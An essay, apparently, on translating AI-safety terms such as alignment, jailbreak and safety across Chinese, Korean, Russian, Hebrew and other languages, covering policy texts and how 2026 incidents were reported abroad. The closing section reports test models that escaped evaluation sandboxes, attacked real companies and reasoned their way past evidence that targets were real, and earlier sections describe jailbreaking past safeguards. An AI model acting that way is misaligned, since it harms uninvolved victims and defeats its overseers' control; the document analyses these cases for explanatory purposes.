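Chinese engineers use *duiqi* for several kinds of matching. In machine translation, it means pairing the words of two languages, and in work on images, it means matching a picture with its caption. It is also office slang in Chinese technology companies, where colleagues who *duiqi* before a meeting agree on what to tell the boss. Research papers often add a word before it to make it more specific, as in 偏好对齐 (preference alignment) or 意图对齐 (intent alignment).

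The combination 价值对齐 (*jiazhi duiqi*), "value alignment", has entered state documents. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual study from a university centre for security policy, quotes it from version 2.0 of TC260's framework. The framework lists value alignment, technical safeguards and collaborative governance among the elements of trustworthy AI that should help prevent loss of control. TC260 doesn't specify whose values it means in that passage.

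China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold the "core socialist values", so an official at the country's internet regulator may assume that "value alignment" includes keeping a chatbot politically acceptable. A researcher in London who reads the term in the English version will more likely think of human values in general. The translation is correct word for word, and no better English term exists, so the remedy is a note explaining the two readings.

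Adding "value" also narrows the term. The agent that ran to the wrong place for its coin had learned the wrong goal, and it would be odd to call this a problem with its values, so *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐) doesn't cover the case as *duiqi* does. A translator working from plain "alignment" in English therefore shouldn't use the longer term just because it looks more official.

In English, "misalignment" is visibly related to "alignment", but the Chinese terms may not be. Tsinghua CISS's glossary also quotes a Chinese white paper on AI agents, in which "objective-function misalignment" is the English for 目标函数失配. The last two characters, *shipei*, mean "mismatch" and share no characters with *duiqi* (对齐), so someone who searches Chinese documents for 对齐 will miss this passage. A good glossary would list both words under one heading.

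Some official texts don't use the term. The Chinese summary of the 2025 report, for example, doesn't contain 对齐. One of the open research questions it lists is how to design general-purpose AI so that its behaviour is reliable (行为可靠). Reliable behaviour is a narrower idea than alignment, since a system can reliably do the wrong thing, but a minister can understand it without a definition.

### Words for "jailbreak"

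People jailbroke phones before they jailbroke chatbots. Apple restricted what software could run on early iPhones, and owners who removed the restrictions could install whatever they liked. "Jail" was already a Unix term for a closed-off area that a program can't leave. In 2010, US officials exempted phone jailbreaking from a law against bypassing digital locks, and many owners saw it as their right, since they had paid for the phone.

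| Language | Word | Type | Other meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | *yueyu* (越狱) | Calque | Escaping from prison |
| Japanese | *jeirubureiku* (ジェイルブレイク) | Loanword | None outside computing |
| Japanese | *datsugoku* (脱獄) | Calque | Escaping from prison |
| Korean | *tarok* (탈옥) | Calque | Escaping from prison |
| Russian | *dzheilbreik* (джейлбрейк) | Loanword | None outside computing |
| Russian | *vzlom* (взлом) | Native word | Burglary, hacking |
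| Ukrainian | *dzheilbreik* (джейлбрейк) | Loanword | None outside computing |
| Ukrainian | *zlam* (злам) | Native word | Breaking, hacking |
| Spanish | *jailbreak* | Loanword | None outside computing |
| French | *jailbreak* | Loanword | None outside computing |
| French | *débridage* | Native word | Removing the speed limiter from a moped |
| German | *Jailbreak* | Loanword | None outside computing |
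| Arabic | *kasr al-himaya* (كسر الحماية) | Phrase | "Breaking the protection", for example of copied software |
| Hebrew | *pritza* (פריצה) | Native word | Break-in, hacking |

Most of these words, like the loanwords, are also used for jailbreaking phones, so readers who remember that sense will find them familiar. Those readers may also wrongly assume that people own the system they jailbreak, as they did with phones, but a chatbot usually runs on the company's computers. They may also expect a jailbreak to last, as it did on a phone at least until the next update, but a user who talks a chatbot past its safeguards normally changes nothing for the next user.

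People can make lasting changes to models that anyone can download and modify. Recital 110 of the AI Act seems to cover such changes with a separate phrase, "the potential to remove guardrails", which comes straight after "release and distribution strategies" in a list of factors that affect risk. Removing guardrails is closer to jailbreaking a phone than to jailbreaking a model in a chat window, so the official translation of this phrase is an imperfect match for "jailbreak", though it may tempt a translator who needs a respectable word.

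### Escapes, break-ins and attacks

*Yueyu*, *datsugoku* and *tarok* all describe a prisoner's escape. In a real escape the prisoner is the culprit, so a headline about an "AI *tarok*" can suggest that an AI system has broken free by itself, which would be much closer to loss of control. It also leaves out the user who tricked the model and presents the developer only as a careless guard. Writers can avoid this by using a full sentence that names the user. In Chinese, for example, they can expand 模型越狱 ("model jailbreak") to 用户使模型越狱 ("a user makes the model escape").

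*Vzlom*, *zlam* and *pritza* suggest breaking in rather than breaking out. They make the user sound like a burglar and the developer and the model like victims. This is fair to someone who seeks instructions for a weapon, but less fair to a student who phrases a question oddly and receives an answer that the developer meant to block. Because these are also the everyday words for hacking, readers may assume that an intruder stole data or entered the company's servers. A lawyer may look for the offence of unauthorised access, although the user may only have typed into a public website.

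French *débridage*, the word for removing a moped's speed limiter, also implies that the user is at fault, but it suggests a minor teenage offence. In one respect it describes the technology better than the other words do, because the model could always produce the forbidden text, just as the moped could always go faster. Arabic *kasr al-himaya* ("breaking the protection") refers only to the damage, so readers can blame whoever broke the protection or whoever built it badly.

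Drafters of official texts often avoid the jailbreak metaphor. The Chinese summary of the 2025 report doesn't contain *yueyu*. In one passage, "adversaries" (对手) find new ways to evade (规避) safeguards, and in another, "users" (用户) with moderate skills get round (绕过) them. The act is much the same, but the choice of noun makes the person an enemy rather than a customer. The summary also uses 规避 for AI systems that look for ways to evade human oversight, so the verb alone doesn't show whether a person or a machine is evading something. A translator who uses it should keep the subject in the sentence.

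TC260's framework uses 提示词攻击, "prompt attack", in its explanation of guardrails. Calling a prompt an attack blames the person who wrote it, even if that person was a tester the company hired. The term also covers failed attempts, which "jailbreak" by definition does not.

The English version in Tsinghua CISS's glossary translates this term as "prompt injection attacks". Many specialists reserve "prompt injection" for instructions hidden in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, in which case the user may be the victim. An English reader could conclude that TC260's guardrails are only for hidden instructions, but the Chinese term covers jailbreaks as well.

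In the Council of the EU's French text of the AI Act, recital 115 includes the phrase *contournement des mesures de sécurité*, "circumvention of safety measures". The phrase has no subject, so it doesn't identify who is to blame. The sentence around it lists circumvention, along with accidental leaks and model theft, among the things a provider's cybersecurity protection should take into account. The drafters thus make clear that the provider has to prevent circumvention without specifying who does it. Regulators usually want this, so this kind of phrase is the best choice for a law.

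Sober legal terms can also mislead. Recital 114 of the same text refers to *essais contradictoires* of models, where the English has "adversarial testing". In these tests, testers act as attackers and may try to jailbreak the model. But in French legal language, *contradictoire* describes a procedure in which both sides can put their case, and an *expertise contradictoire* is an expert examination with both parties present. A French lawyer might therefore assume that the test involves a second party.

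What counts as a jailbreak also depends on what the safeguards are for. According to the glossary, TC260's guardrails should restrict output that is 不符合预期 ("not as expected") and keep output controllable, compliant and safe. Compliance includes following China's rules on political content. A user who gets a Chinese chatbot to discuss a banned subject has therefore jailbroken it, although many people elsewhere would see no harm in the answer. An explanatory phrase should refer to content that the model's safeguards are meant to block rather than "harmful content", because countries may disagree about what is harmful.

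### One sentence in three Chinese versions

Back-translation means translating a text back into its original language to expose shifts in meaning. It would have caught an error in Tsinghua CISS's glossary, where the Chinese text is a warning about what could happen if people fail to control AI's knowledge of weapons effectively, but the English reads "Without insufficient management", which reverses the condition.

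Metaphors are harder to check by back-translation. A specialist who sees 越狱 will automatically write "jailbreak", which matches the original even if the intended readers would misunderstand the term. The back-translator should therefore resemble those readers, should not have seen the original, and should write down their own understanding of the words.

Suppose a regulator needs a Chinese translation of the sentence "Users can jailbreak even a well-aligned model." The translation will appear in a guide for officials who buy chatbots for public services and have never studied AI. The author has confirmed that "well-aligned" means aligned with the developer's intentions.

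| Version | Chinese | Literal back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Calques | 即使是对齐良好的模型，用户也能让它越狱。 | Even with a well lined-up model, users can make it escape from prison. |
| Terms from TC260's framework | 即使模型已实现价值对齐，仍可能遭受提示词攻击。 | Even if a model has achieved value alignment, it may still suffer prompt attacks. |
| Explanation | 即使模型总体上能按开发者的意图行事，用户仍可能绕过其防护措施，使其输出本应拒绝提供的内容。 | Even if a model generally acts as its developer intends, users may still get round its safeguards and make it output content that it should have refused to provide. |

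Literal translations of "alignment" and "jailbreak" would suit a research paper, whose readers know both terms. An official who doesn't know them would take the first to mean being in a straight line and the second to mean an escape, and may well conclude that the guide is about runaway AI.

The version with TC260's terms looks the most authoritative but is the least accurate. It leaves out the users, and "value alignment" adds values, which the author didn't mention. Officials reading it no longer learn that the attack may work, and since anyone can attack any model, the sentence now conveys almost nothing. A translator who has to use these terms, for example in a commentary on the framework, should at least add that an attack can succeed.

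The explanatory version is the best choice for these readers because it names the developer and the user and describes what goes wrong. Writing it also exposed a problem that is easy to miss in the English. A model that always acted as its developer intended would never be jailbroken, so "well-aligned" can only mean that the model usually acts as intended. The Chinese therefore includes 总体上 ("generally").

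Its drawback is length, at 42 characters against 18 for the calques. The officials will also need to recognise the short terms when they meet them elsewhere. The guide could therefore give each short term and its English equivalent in brackets at first use: 即使模型总体上能按开发者的意图行事（对齐，alignment），用户仍可能绕过其防护措施，使其输出本应拒绝提供的内容（越狱，jailbreak）。 After that, it can use 对齐 and 越狱 alone, but its headings should use 绕过防护措施 ("getting round safeguards") because some officials will read only the headings.

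## Reading official texts for the threat behind the word "safety"

Governments often use "safety" in AI documents without defining it, so a translator can learn more from the surrounding words than from a dictionary. If "safety" keeps appearing near "injury" and "recall", the drafters were probably thinking of faulty products, whereas "sabotage" and "border" suggest they were thinking of enemies.

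Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used software to apply this idea to official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China, published from 2023 to 2025. They conclude that the three share a vocabulary but use it to govern different things. If they are right, an agreement on "AI safety" could be empty even if every word in it were translated perfectly. Their method is easy to copy, and their tables show how much evidence supports each number, which is sometimes very little.

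### How the study measured meaning

Guo and Zhang's collection includes laws, executive documents and strategic statements. They name one example of each: the EU's AI Act, the American Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Their software joined fixed phrases such as "high risk" into single units. Chinese has no spaces between words, so they split the text into words with jieba, a standard program, and their own dictionary of more than 200 policy terms.

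The software then moved a 15-word window along each text, one word at a time, and recorded which words shared a window. Guo and Zhang chose 15 because that is roughly the length of a complex clause in a policy document.

Common words share windows by chance, so raw counts would mostly turn up "AI" and "system". Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words meet with how often they would meet if the words were scattered at random:

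PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both words. Because rare pairs can reach very high scores, Guo and Zhang divide by the highest value that a pair of that rarity could reach:

NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / −log₂ P(x, y)

The normalised score is 1 if two words appear only together, 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and negative if they do so less often.

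In the American figures, for example, "safety" is in 280 windows, "robustness" is in 15, and 14 windows contain both. Guo and Zhang don't give the total number of windows, but a total of 2,012 reproduces their scores. By chance, the two words would share 280 × 15 / 2,012 windows, or about 2.1. They share 14, which is 6.7 times as many, and log₂ 6.7 is about 2.75. The pair occurs in one window in 144, and log₂ 144 is about 7.17. Dividing 2.75 by 7.17 gives a score of 0.383.

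Guo and Zhang next drew a network for each government, linking two words if their score was high enough. A word's degree centrality is the share of the other words it is linked to. "High risk" scores 0.367 in the EU network because it is linked to 18 of the 49 other words. Eigenvector centrality also accounts for how important those linked words are. Guo and Zhang use it to find the mechanisms through which a government acts.

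| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan* (安全) (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "conformity assessment" (0.455) | "education" (0.437) | 生成合成, "generation and synthesis" (0.484) |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" or *anquan* | "health" (0.517) | "robustness" (0.383) | 稳定, "stability" (0.242) |

They infer from this that the EU treats AI as a product that must be certified before sale, so safety means not harming anyone's health. American officials treat it as a system to improve, with each sector managing its own risks. Chinese officials treat it as part of society's infrastructure, which the state has to keep stable.

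### What the numbers can support

The European result has the most evidence behind it. "Safety" occurs 154 times in the EU texts and "health" 83 times, and the two words appear together in 715 text windows. A translator can be fairly confident that "safety" in these texts has a good deal to do with people's health.

The American result is much weaker because the top two words, "robustness" and "reliability", each occur only once in the whole American collection. A single mention of a word falls into 15 consecutive windows, and "robustness" is in exactly 15. One sentence listing the qualities of a good system could have produced both results. Among words with more than a handful of mentions, the closest neighbours of "safety" are "product" (0.192), the idea that is supposed to distinguish the Europeans, and "harm" (0.182).

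The Chinese score for "stability" isn't comparable with the European score for "health". It is lower even though "stability" has *anquan* nearby in 128 of its 135 windows (95%), while "health" has "safety" nearby in 73%. This is because *anquan* is in more than a third of all Chinese windows, so finding it near a given word is less surprising. Even 权益 ("rights and interests"), which never occurs without *anquan* nearby, scores only 0.225. Comparing rankings within each country is safer. "Stability" still ranks first in China, although that ranking is based on about nine mentions.

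Guo and Zhang also call *anquan* a "super-node" that ties technical matters to political ones, but their tables give little support for this. *Anquan* has a degree centrality of 0.286, the same as "safety" in both the European and the American networks. Its betweenness, which measures how often a word lies on the shortest path between two others, is 0.051. That is almost the same as American "safety" at 0.050, and far below 研发 ("research and development") at 0.298. The software also kept extra links for a few protected words, including "safety", so part of their prominence comes from the method.

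A less visible problem is that the window probably covers much shorter passages in Chinese than in English. In the American collection, 49 terms account for more than nine-tenths of all the words that the window passed over. No ordinary English text consists almost entirely of words like "risk" and "privacy", so the software must have removed nearly everything else first, and 15 of the remaining words may span a whole paragraph. The 49 main Chinese terms make up only about a third of their collection, so words that count as neighbours in English might not count in Chinese.

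The choice of documents matters even more, but Guo and Zhang don't publish a list of them or say how long they are. The AI Act sets up a system of conformity assessment, so the term is bound to be prominent there, while there is no reason for a diplomatic statement like China's initiative to mention inspectors. The terms with the highest eigenvector centrality in China include "content", "identifier" and "add". These look like the vocabulary of a rule on labelling AI-generated content, and one such rule might be enough to produce the finding that China governs "the information stream". President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, so a negotiator who used the American results in 2026 would be relying partly on the previous administration's policy.

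The Chinese dictionary also raises doubts. If it lists 国家安全 ("national security") as one word, each mention of that phrase isn't counted towards *anquan*. If it doesn't, each mention adds to the count and makes *anquan* look more political. Either decision is defensible, but readers can't see which one Guo and Zhang made. Joining words into phrases went wrong in the English texts. The list of neighbours of European "safety" includes "high risk" twice, each time with a count of one, though the phrase occurs 440 times in the collection.

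### Do they govern different things?

Better counts wouldn't settle the larger claim, because neighbouring words show which aspects of AI the drafters discuss, and governments can discuss different aspects of the same thing. If a hospital chatbot makes up a drug dose, an official in Brussels may see a defective product, one in Washington an unreliable system, and one in Beijing a service whose provider is responsible for its output. Engineers from all three places could still agree on a test for made-up doses.

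Guo and Zhang would reply that agreeing on the test isn't enough. "Safety" triggers a different administrative procedure in each country, so a pass in one may not count in another, however sincerely both sides want to cooperate. This is a real obstacle and a good reason for drafters to specify which procedure a word triggers. But different procedures can still test the same thing, and governments sometimes overcome the difference by agreeing to recognise each other's tests.

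A fairer test of the claim would compare documents from the same country. If a Chinese labelling rule and a Chinese diplomatic statement differ as much as Chinese and European texts do, the study has measured differences between types of document rather than types of government. Nobody seems to have made this comparison with software, but two groups of China specialists have closely read different Chinese documents and reached very different conclusions about what *anquan* means.

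### Two readings of Chinese documents

In March 2025, China's internet regulator released standards in the name of AI safety. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argues that these standards build information control into the testing of AI models. The standards list 31 main risks. Some would be familiar anywhere, but violations of "core socialist values" come first, including "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers have to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month.

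One of the bodies that drafted the standards helped write a set of sample questions that treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism". The group also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave a stock answer about the government's good work and named no programmes.

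Sheehan and Singer, of the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studied version 2.0 of TC260's framework, from September 2025. Its drafters sort risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as models that make up facts. Application risks come from the way people use it, for example to make deepfakes. Derivative risks are wider effects on society. Jiang's examples in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) include falling demand for labour, data centres' heavy use of electricity, land and water, and emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. The drafters also grade risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and on what scale.

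Commentators disagree on whether the class of derivative risks was new in 2025. SESEC counts two classes in the 2024 version and three in 2025, while Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds all three in 2024. They probably disagree because the concern appeared before the heading did. Sheehan and Singer quote a line from the 2024 text about AI changing traditional views on employment, fertility and education, which in 2025 would have belonged under derivative risks. Someone who compared only the headings would date the concern a year too late.

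Sheehan and Singer were most struck by the drafters' attention to large-scale dangers. They warn that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", and that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They recommend excluding sensitive data on such weapons from training. They also discuss the loss of human control over AI. A regulator who cared only about censorship would have little reason to worry about these dangers.

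Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 wrote the document mainly for a domestic audience, which seems right. China released it during its own cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version quickly led to Chinese technical standards. These passages could also be meant to impress foreigners, since the document has an official English translation and its drafters describe the first version as a way to promote consensus among governments.

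The two readings are largely compatible because the documents have different purposes. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has to file it with the regulator and meet the standards, so the China Media Project's reading explains what the company must do and why its chatbot avoids certain subjects. Sheehan and Singer's reading of the non-binding framework explains which dangers the experts who advise the regulator have begun to take seriously, and which standards may follow. Sheehan and Singer accept that control over political content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules and expect that to continue. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* likewise describes earlier regulation as focused on filing, content moderation and data, until a May 2026 policy turned to AI agents.

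Either reading can also be overinterpreted. Three chatbots' answers to a question about Uyghur culture don't show whether their developers also test if the chatbots will help with weapons, and a paragraph on weapons in a voluntary framework doesn't show that anyone enforces it.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers both catastrophic risks and illegal content. It calls for research into agreed rules on catastrophic AI risks, and it lists "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) beside national security and the public interest among the things that AI may endanger. But when it explains how attackers get a model past its guardrails, it mentions the output of illegal information (违法信息) as the result, which in China can mean banned political speech as well as bomb-making instructions.

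The new version isn't binding either. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. Its wording may therefore affect a company long before it becomes law.

### Whose interests do American terms serve?

Chinese scholars read American vocabulary with the same suspicion. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay from Tsinghua University, Dong (2025) argues that countries now compete over how to define AI risk. When Americans talk about "existential risks" from "frontier models", they draw attention to the most advanced systems, which Silicon Valley builds. American companies then appear both as the source of the danger and as indispensable partners in controlling it.

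Dong argues that the Americans, Europeans and Chinese all choose terms that serve their own interests. "Trustworthy AI" suits the Europeans, who have long experience of regulating data, while China's slogan that AI safety is a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Companies also choose terms this way. "Alignment" plays to OpenAI's strengths in research and "constitutional AI" to Anthropic's.

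The essay is useful as a warning that no side's terms are neutral, but Dong gives no evidence about why anyone chose them. A company can benefit from a phrase it didn't coin. Dong accepts that a phrase that benefits a company can still describe a real danger, and says that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks.

Chinese officials have also begun to use similar language. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing AI down. Still, its appearance in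 the Party's journal suggests that the idea of existential risk doesn't serve only American firms.

The American critics Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a related charge in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations use speculative "existential" risks and a supposed arms race with China to take over decisions about how much risk is acceptable. They contrast this with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, but held that in a democracy experts only calculate the risks and society decides which ones to accept.

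Khlaaf and Myers West agree with Dong that the vocabulary gives AI companies power, but they think it harms the United States by helping unreliable systems get into the armed forces and critical infrastructure. Saying that a term serves American firms is therefore a different accusation from saying that it serves America, and an interpreter at a tense meeting should be careful not to translate one as the other.

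Translators can ask the author for wording the other side can check, though they can't remove the politics from these terms. "Frontier model" refers to different systems every few months, so a drafter might replace it with "the most capable models available on the date of signing", or with a measurable threshold. "Existential risk" becomes easier to discuss if the author names the outcome, such as human extinction.

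### A procedure for another country's texts

A reader can do the following with a spreadsheet and no special software.

1. Collect one kind of document at a time, and keep laws apart from strategies and speeches. Note who issued each one, whether anyone has to obey it and whether it is still in force. The official announcement often helps. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), for example, shows that the internet regulator guided the work on version 3.0 and that TC260 released it at the opening of the national cybersecurity week.
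2. Find every use of the word in the original language. Decide in advance whether a compound such as "national security" counts, and write the decision down.
3. Copy out each full sentence. Beside it, note who or what causes the harm and who or what suffers it. If the drafters don't say, write "not stated" and resist guessing.
4. Count the answers, and record how many separate mentions and documents lie behind each. Five words from one list in one document are a single piece of evidence.
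5. Split the documents into two groups, for instance by ministry, and compare them. If they differ sharply, report what each ministry fears and don't speak of a national view.
6. Look at what officials enforce, such as application forms, test questions and fines. If a danger appears in every speech but on no form, companies can ignore it for now.

Step 3 usually teaches the most. Here it is for four risks in version 3.0, all of which TC260 lists as 安全风险 ("*anquan* risks"):

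| Risk | Who or what causes the harm | Who or what suffers it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or malicious instructions make a model output illegal information | Attackers | Not stated |
| Export controls cut off chips and software | "Certain countries" (个别国家) | The global AI supply chain |
| Robots make mistakes in factories, surgery or traffic | Faulty models, sensors or hardware | People, production and the robots themselves |
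| AI lets unskilled people carry out complex cyberattacks | Attackers | Computer networks |

Using "safety risk" in all four places in English would be defensible, but most readers would think only of the robots. Before translating the first row, a translator needs to ask the Chinese side which information is illegal and whom it harms.

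## Explaining AI risk in countries under sustained cyberattack

Some officials deal every week with the kinds of attackers listed in tables of AI risks. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In March 2013, other hackers wiped tens of thousands of computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters. Officials who remember such attacks expect a digital disaster to have an attacker behind it. Even with a good translation, they may misunderstand a briefing about an AI system that goes wrong without one.

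People in countries under sustained cyberattack may focus on human enemies and overlook the possibility that a system can fail by itself. Officials there may find AI safety easier to adopt because they already use cybersecurity terms such as "exploit", "red team" (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and "incident report". People may also take "losing control of AI" to mean that an enemy or a foreign supplier has gained control of it. These are guesses, and Taiwan is the best place to check them, since it publishes figures on the attacks and adopted a general AI law in January 2026. South Korean documents and Israeli and Ukrainian writing help with particular points.

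### Taiwan's AI law

Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.63 million attempted Chinese intrusions into the island's critical infrastructure each day in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *China launched 2.63 million daily cyberattacks against Taiwan in 2025* (2026). That is about 30 a second, and 6% more than in 2024. Attempts against energy and hospitals rose most. The bureau also identified at least 20 attacks on major hospitals with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

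The bureau didn't say how many attempts succeeded. A single automated scan can produce thousands of attempts, so the figure is better evidence of constant pressure than of damage. Beijing rejects the figure, and in Taiwan Security Monitor's *The DPP authorities repeatedly direct military intelligence agencies and online troll forces*, a Chinese government spokesman accuses Taiwan of making up such claims and carrying out cyberattacks itself. A briefer can avoid this dispute by attributing the number to the bureau.

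Despite the number of attacks, Taiwan's AI Basic Act, promulgated ten days after the bureau's report, puts the National Science and Technology Council in charge of AI policy rather than the army or the cyber agency. The premier convenes a strategy committee of ministers, experts, companies and local governments. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, which also oversees government cybersecurity, writes a framework for classifying risks, and each sector's regulator then makes its own rules. If the Act conflicts with other legislation, officials should favour new technology and services, provided they follow the Act's basic principles. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the premier gave government agencies until July to assess the risks of the AI they use.

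Attackers are more prominent in the Act's principle on safety. Its heading is 資安與安全, *zi'an* and *anquan*. *Zi'an*, short for "information security", is the everyday Taiwanese word for cybersecurity, so Taiwan already has a word for much of what Zhao wants *anbao* to mean on the mainland. But the sentence below the heading mixes the two terms. It requires *zi'an* protection and precautions against "*anquan* threats and attacks" to keep systems robust and safe. The drafters thus treat safety mainly as the result of good defences, so the principle gives little guidance to a hospital whose chatbot makes up drug doses.

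Article 5 would be more useful to the hospital because it requires the government to prevent AI applications from harming people's lives, bodies, freedom or property. The article also covers bias, discrimination, false advertising and misinformation, and it lists national security between social order and the environment. Most of these harms can happen without an attacker.

Neither misalignment nor loss of control appears in the Act. The nearest idea is that AI should "allow human supervision" (允許人類監督), which the drafters put under human autonomy, next to dignity and cultural values. They also define AI as a system able to operate autonomously. A briefer can combine the two and ask how people would supervise an autonomous system that evaded their oversight. This introduces loss of control in words that Taiwanese officials already have to apply.

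The briefer should check the table of risk types in the digital ministry's risk classification framework of July 2026 before calling the idea new in Taiwan. Tseng and Cheng, in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, describe it as a common guideline for sector regulators. Tseng, in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*, describes the risks it covers as civilian, so a defence official may not know the framework. Searches for Taiwanese texts should use 人工智慧 for "artificial intelligence", because a search for the mainland's term, 人工智能, will miss most of them.

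### South Korea and Israel

South Korea adopted a law that both promotes and regulates AI. According to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the act merges 19 bills and has been in force since January 2026. It sets up a national committee and a safety institute, and supports the industry with research money, data infrastructure and help for small firms.

The idea of loss of control appears in South Korea. Slides from the country's AI safety institute (Korea AISI, 2025) show how the ethical questions have grown with the technology. For AI that makes judgments about people, the questions include fairness and who is responsible for accidents. Generative AI adds copyright and the difficulty of telling real material from fake. For general-purpose AI, the question is whether humans will be able to control it later, which the institute labels *tongjeseong*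 (통제성), "controllability". Other ministries may not share this concern, since the slides aren't law and it is the institute's job to think about such questions. But the idea evidently exists within a government that also has to worry about North Korea.

Hebrew has separate nouns for security (*bitachon*) and safety from accidents (*betichut*), so a briefer can signal with one word that the subject is accidents rather than attacks. A Ukrainian briefer, who has only *bezpeka* for both, needs a whole sentence to make the distinction. Yigal Unna, who headed Israel's National Cyber Directorate from 2018 to 2022, wrote in 2026 about what cyber and information warfare mean for *bitachon leumi*, national security. His focus on attackers doesn't show that he would think of AI in the same way, since his subject is cyberattacks.

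### The testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026, two American AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had entered real organisations' computer systems. The tests measure how well a model can hack. A tester describes a fictional company, hides a piece of information on one of its simulated machines, and tells the model to break in and find it.

In one case, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but didn't know which model was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes how OpenAI then came forward and said that its own test models had escaped. Until then, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the breach was a deliberate attack or a test that had gone wrong. If the platform had been in Taipei or Kyiv, many people would have suspected China or Russia.

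Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three more cases, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an Israeli company that built the tests. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. A third broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time it published these findings had noticed anything.

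In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". "Harness" here means the software around a model in a test, so a translator should avoid the word for a horse's harness. OpenAI's models had used an unknown flaw to break out, whereas the Claude models had gone through an opening that people had left. By Anthropic's account, the Claude models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise.

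In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that judgment. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, from various points in the record, changing the evidence it saw. The model still attacked when they made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. They called this "biased reasoning" and the willingness to risk harm for the task "recklessness", and classed both as misalignment. They also regretted having made claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

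The September judgment seems better supported because it rests on experiments as well as on the model's own statements. A separate incident also supports it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute too, and there the institute had given it internet access deliberately, so a connection left open by mistake can't explain what it did.

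But the test was badly set up. Anthropic still believes that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. The victims suffered a real intrusion. "Cyberattack" describes what happened to them, "testing accident" describes how the model got internet access, and "misalignment" describes what it did with that access, so the three terms are compatible.

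### How the incidents were reported abroad

Most of the early reports followed the July disclosures. Dmytro Syzov's *Anthropic стверджує, що її ШІ моделі порушили безпеку трьох компаній* (2026) covered Anthropic's cases in Ukrainian, and PostToday's *Anthropic รับ AI 'Claude' หลุดแฮ็กระบบ 3 บริษัทระหว่างการทดสอบ* (2026) covered them in Thai. Thailand's national cyber response team, ThaiCERT, published an English bulletin on OpenAI's case, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). In the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, *After OpenAI, Anthropic reveals AI hacking incidents linked to Israeli startup Irregular* reported on the local company's part in the incidents. The OECD's incident monitor filed the Anthropic cases with an AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026). In the trade press, ITPro published *Anthropic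 joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*.

| Source | Case | Wording | Impression it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Anthropic | "harness and operational failure" | Testing accident |
| Anthropic, September | Anthropic | "biased reasoning", "recklessness" | Misalignment |
| Syzov, Ukrainian | Anthropic | порушили безпеку, "violated the security" | Intrusion, with an accident as its cause |
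| PostToday, Thai | Anthropic | หลุดแฮ็กระบบ, "slipped loose and hacked systems" | Escape and cyberattack |
| ThaiCERT, English | OpenAI | "escaped control" | Loss of control |
| Calcalist, English | Anthropic | "AI hacking incidents" | Cyberattack, with an accident as its cause |
| OECD, English | Anthropic | "unauthorized access" | Computer offence |
| ITPro, English | Anthropic | "loss of control", "rogue AI" | Runaway machine |

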